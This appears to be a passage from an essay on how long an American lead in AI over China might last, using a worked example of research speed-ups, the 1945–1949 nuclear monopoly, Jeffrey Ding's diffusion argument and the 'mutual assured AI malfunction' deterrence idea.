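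AI that speeds up AI research could also lengthen the lead. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. It thought most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research. METR had access to internal data, but Anthropic removed from the public version most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the estimate properly. The estimate also covers only one company and one kind of task.

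Chinese researchers can use AI too, for example to write the low-level code that makes experiments run efficiently on a chip. According to scaling01, Kimi K3 is about as good at this as the best American models. So the leader's advantage in research comes mainly from having unreleased models and more chips to run them on.

### A worked example

Suppose the leader is seven months ahead and both sides have been improving at the same pace. AI research then doubles the leader's pace, while the follower's stays the same. Over the next year, the leader makes as much progress as the follower would make in 24 months, and the follower makes 12 months' worth. The gap grows to 7 + 24 − 12 = 19 months, so the follower would need 19 more months to reach the level the leader has reached by then.

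The usual estimates of the lag would not show this. They measure how long ago the leader was where the follower is now. That figure would stay at exactly seven months for the first seven months, because the follower would still be passing levels that the leader reached before it sped up. After a year, it would be only nine and a half months.

If everything the leader discovers still reaches the follower after seven months, the follower's pace also doubles seven months after the leader's does. The lead stays at seven months, but the leader now covers 14 units in that time, twice as many as before.

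| | At the start | After one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| **The follower's pace stays the same** | | | |
| Gap in units | 7 | 19 | 31 |
| Months since the leader was at the follower's level | 7 | 9.5 | 15.5 |
| **Everything leaks after seven months** | | | |
| Gap in units | 7 | 14 | 14 |
| Months since the leader was at the follower's level | 7 | 7 | 7 |

The speed-up of 2024 looked more like the second case. The pace of American progress nearly doubled, but Chinese developers' lag still shrank. It would have grown if they had kept to their old pace. Most of the new methods, such as training models to reason, spread within months.

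The next few years could be different if the extra speed comes from unreleased models rather than ideas that others can copy. A follower that learned a new training method in 2024 could use it at once, but it can't use a rival's private research system and needs enough chips to build its own. If it could raise its pace by half, the gap after a year would be 13 units instead of 19.

By extending the trend on Epoch AI's index, scaling01 estimated that a Chinese model would match Mythos Preview in March 2027, eleven months after Anthropic announced it and nearly eight months after Kimi K3. An eleven-month lag would be longer than the current one of about five months, as one would expect if the leader has recently moved faster.

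### The nuclear monopoly

The United States has had a technological monopoly before, on the atomic bomb. It lasted a little over four years, from the first American test on 16 July 1945 to the first Soviet test on 29 August 1949.

Forecasts of that gap varied widely at the time. In June 1945 a group of scientists in Chicago, led by James Franck, wrote that other countries might need three or four years to overcome the American head start, and eight or ten to draw level if the United States kept working hard. Leslie Groves, the general who ran the bomb project, thought the Soviet Union might need as long as twenty years. In July 1949, less than two months before the first Soviet test, the Central Intelligence Agency still considered mid-1953 the most likely date.

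Groves based his forecast on a chokepoint in uranium. The United States and Britain had been buying up the world's known supplies of high-grade ore, and he thought Soviet industry was too backward to manage without them. The Soviet Union instead used lower-grade ore, much of it from mines in East Germany and Czechoslovakia. The scientists' forecast was closer because they considered what a determined government could do once it knew a bomb was possible. Advanced chips are much harder to replace than uranium ore, but anyone forecasting the effect of chip controls could make the same mistake as Groves.

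The Soviet project also benefited from published information and spying. In August 1945 the American government published a general account of how it had made the bomb, and the Soviet government had it translated. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who worked on the American project, gave the Soviets the design of the plutonium bomb. The historian David Holloway estimates that spying saved the Soviet Union a year or two.

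During those four years the United States had few bombs, and they were of limited use. Its monopoly did not force the Soviet army out of Eastern Europe or stop Stalin from blockading West Berlin in 1948. When the monopoly ended, the United States had around 170 bombs and the Soviet Union had just tested its first. The United States remained ahead in numbers until the late 1970s.

AI could have a similar pair of leads. One country may be first to build a model with a certain ability, while another follows within months. How many copies each can run depends on how many chips it has. Scaling01 points out that in a war it would matter a great deal whether a country had a million of the latest chips or only older, slower ones. A lead in computing power could last for years after both countries had equally good models.

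### What carries over from 1991

The American lead after 1991 covered many kinds of power, so a challenger that caught up in one would still have been behind in the others. The lead in AI is narrower. According to Caixin Global's summary of the Stanford report, the United States leads in top models and private investment, while China leads in research publications and robots. China also makes far more ships, batteries and solar panels than the United States, and in a long war it could put AI into machines on a larger scale.

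Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, argues that being first matters less than most people assume. In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), he studies technologies used throughout the economy, such as electricity and computers. He finds that they changed the balance of power as they were adopted over decades, and that the countries that gained most were those that trained enough engineers to use them. Germany led in the new chemical industry before 1914, but the United States became the leading economy because it spread machine production across many industries. In the 1980s Japan led in consumer electronics and memory chips but did not overtake the United States, which was better at using computers throughout its economy.

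If Ding is right, a seven-month lead in models matters little by itself. If one country gets a technology seven months before another but takes ten years to adopt it, and the other takes eight, the second country finishes seventeen months earlier. Ding has also argued that China is worse at spreading technologies than at inventing them, which would favour the United States even if Chinese models caught up.

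His cases involve technologies that people had to install and learn to use. AI that can do most of this work itself could spread much faster, roughly as Amodei expects. Some military uses don't depend on the wider economy. A government could use a model to break into computer networks without waiting for factories to adopt AI. The argument is therefore stronger for economic power than for a sudden advantage in cyberwar.

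China has been slow to develop jet engines and quiet submarines, but it has followed each new generation of AI models within months. Advanced chips, like jet engines, are harder to copy because making them takes specialised machines and years of practice, so if the American lead in AI lasts, it will probably be because of chips.

Rivals also seem less likely to hold back from competing than they were after 1991. Most governments then made little effort to match American forces, which would have cost hundreds of billions of dollars a year for decades. Building a competitive AI model costs far less, and private companies in China are already doing it for profit. Monteiro thought that rivals could hold back after 1991 because their nuclear deterrents kept them secure. AI could remove that security, and give rivals a much stronger reason to compete, if it helped the leader find hidden submarines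 or disable missile controls.

Rivals might also try to stop the leader directly. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, argues that a state making a bid for AI dominance should expect rivals to sabotage it. They could start with spying and cyberattacks on training runs, and might eventually bomb data centres. The paper argues that because everyone knows this, no state can safely try to pull far ahead. It calls this situation "mutual assured AI malfunction", after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

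This would work as deterrence only if rivals knew when a bid for dominance was under way. Nuclear missiles are visible when they launch, but a company whose research gradually doubles in speed may show nothing unusual from outside. The worked example suggests that public estimates of the lag would reveal the speedup late. Bombing data centres in the United States would also risk a nuclear war, so American leaders might doubt that China would do it.

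Covert sabotage is more plausible and has a precedent. Around 2010, a computer virus called Stuxnet, which most experts attribute to the United States and Israel, destroyed about a thousand of Iran's uranium centrifuges. Iran replaced them within months. A delay that long would not have affected the American position in 1991, but it is about as long as the American lead in AI.
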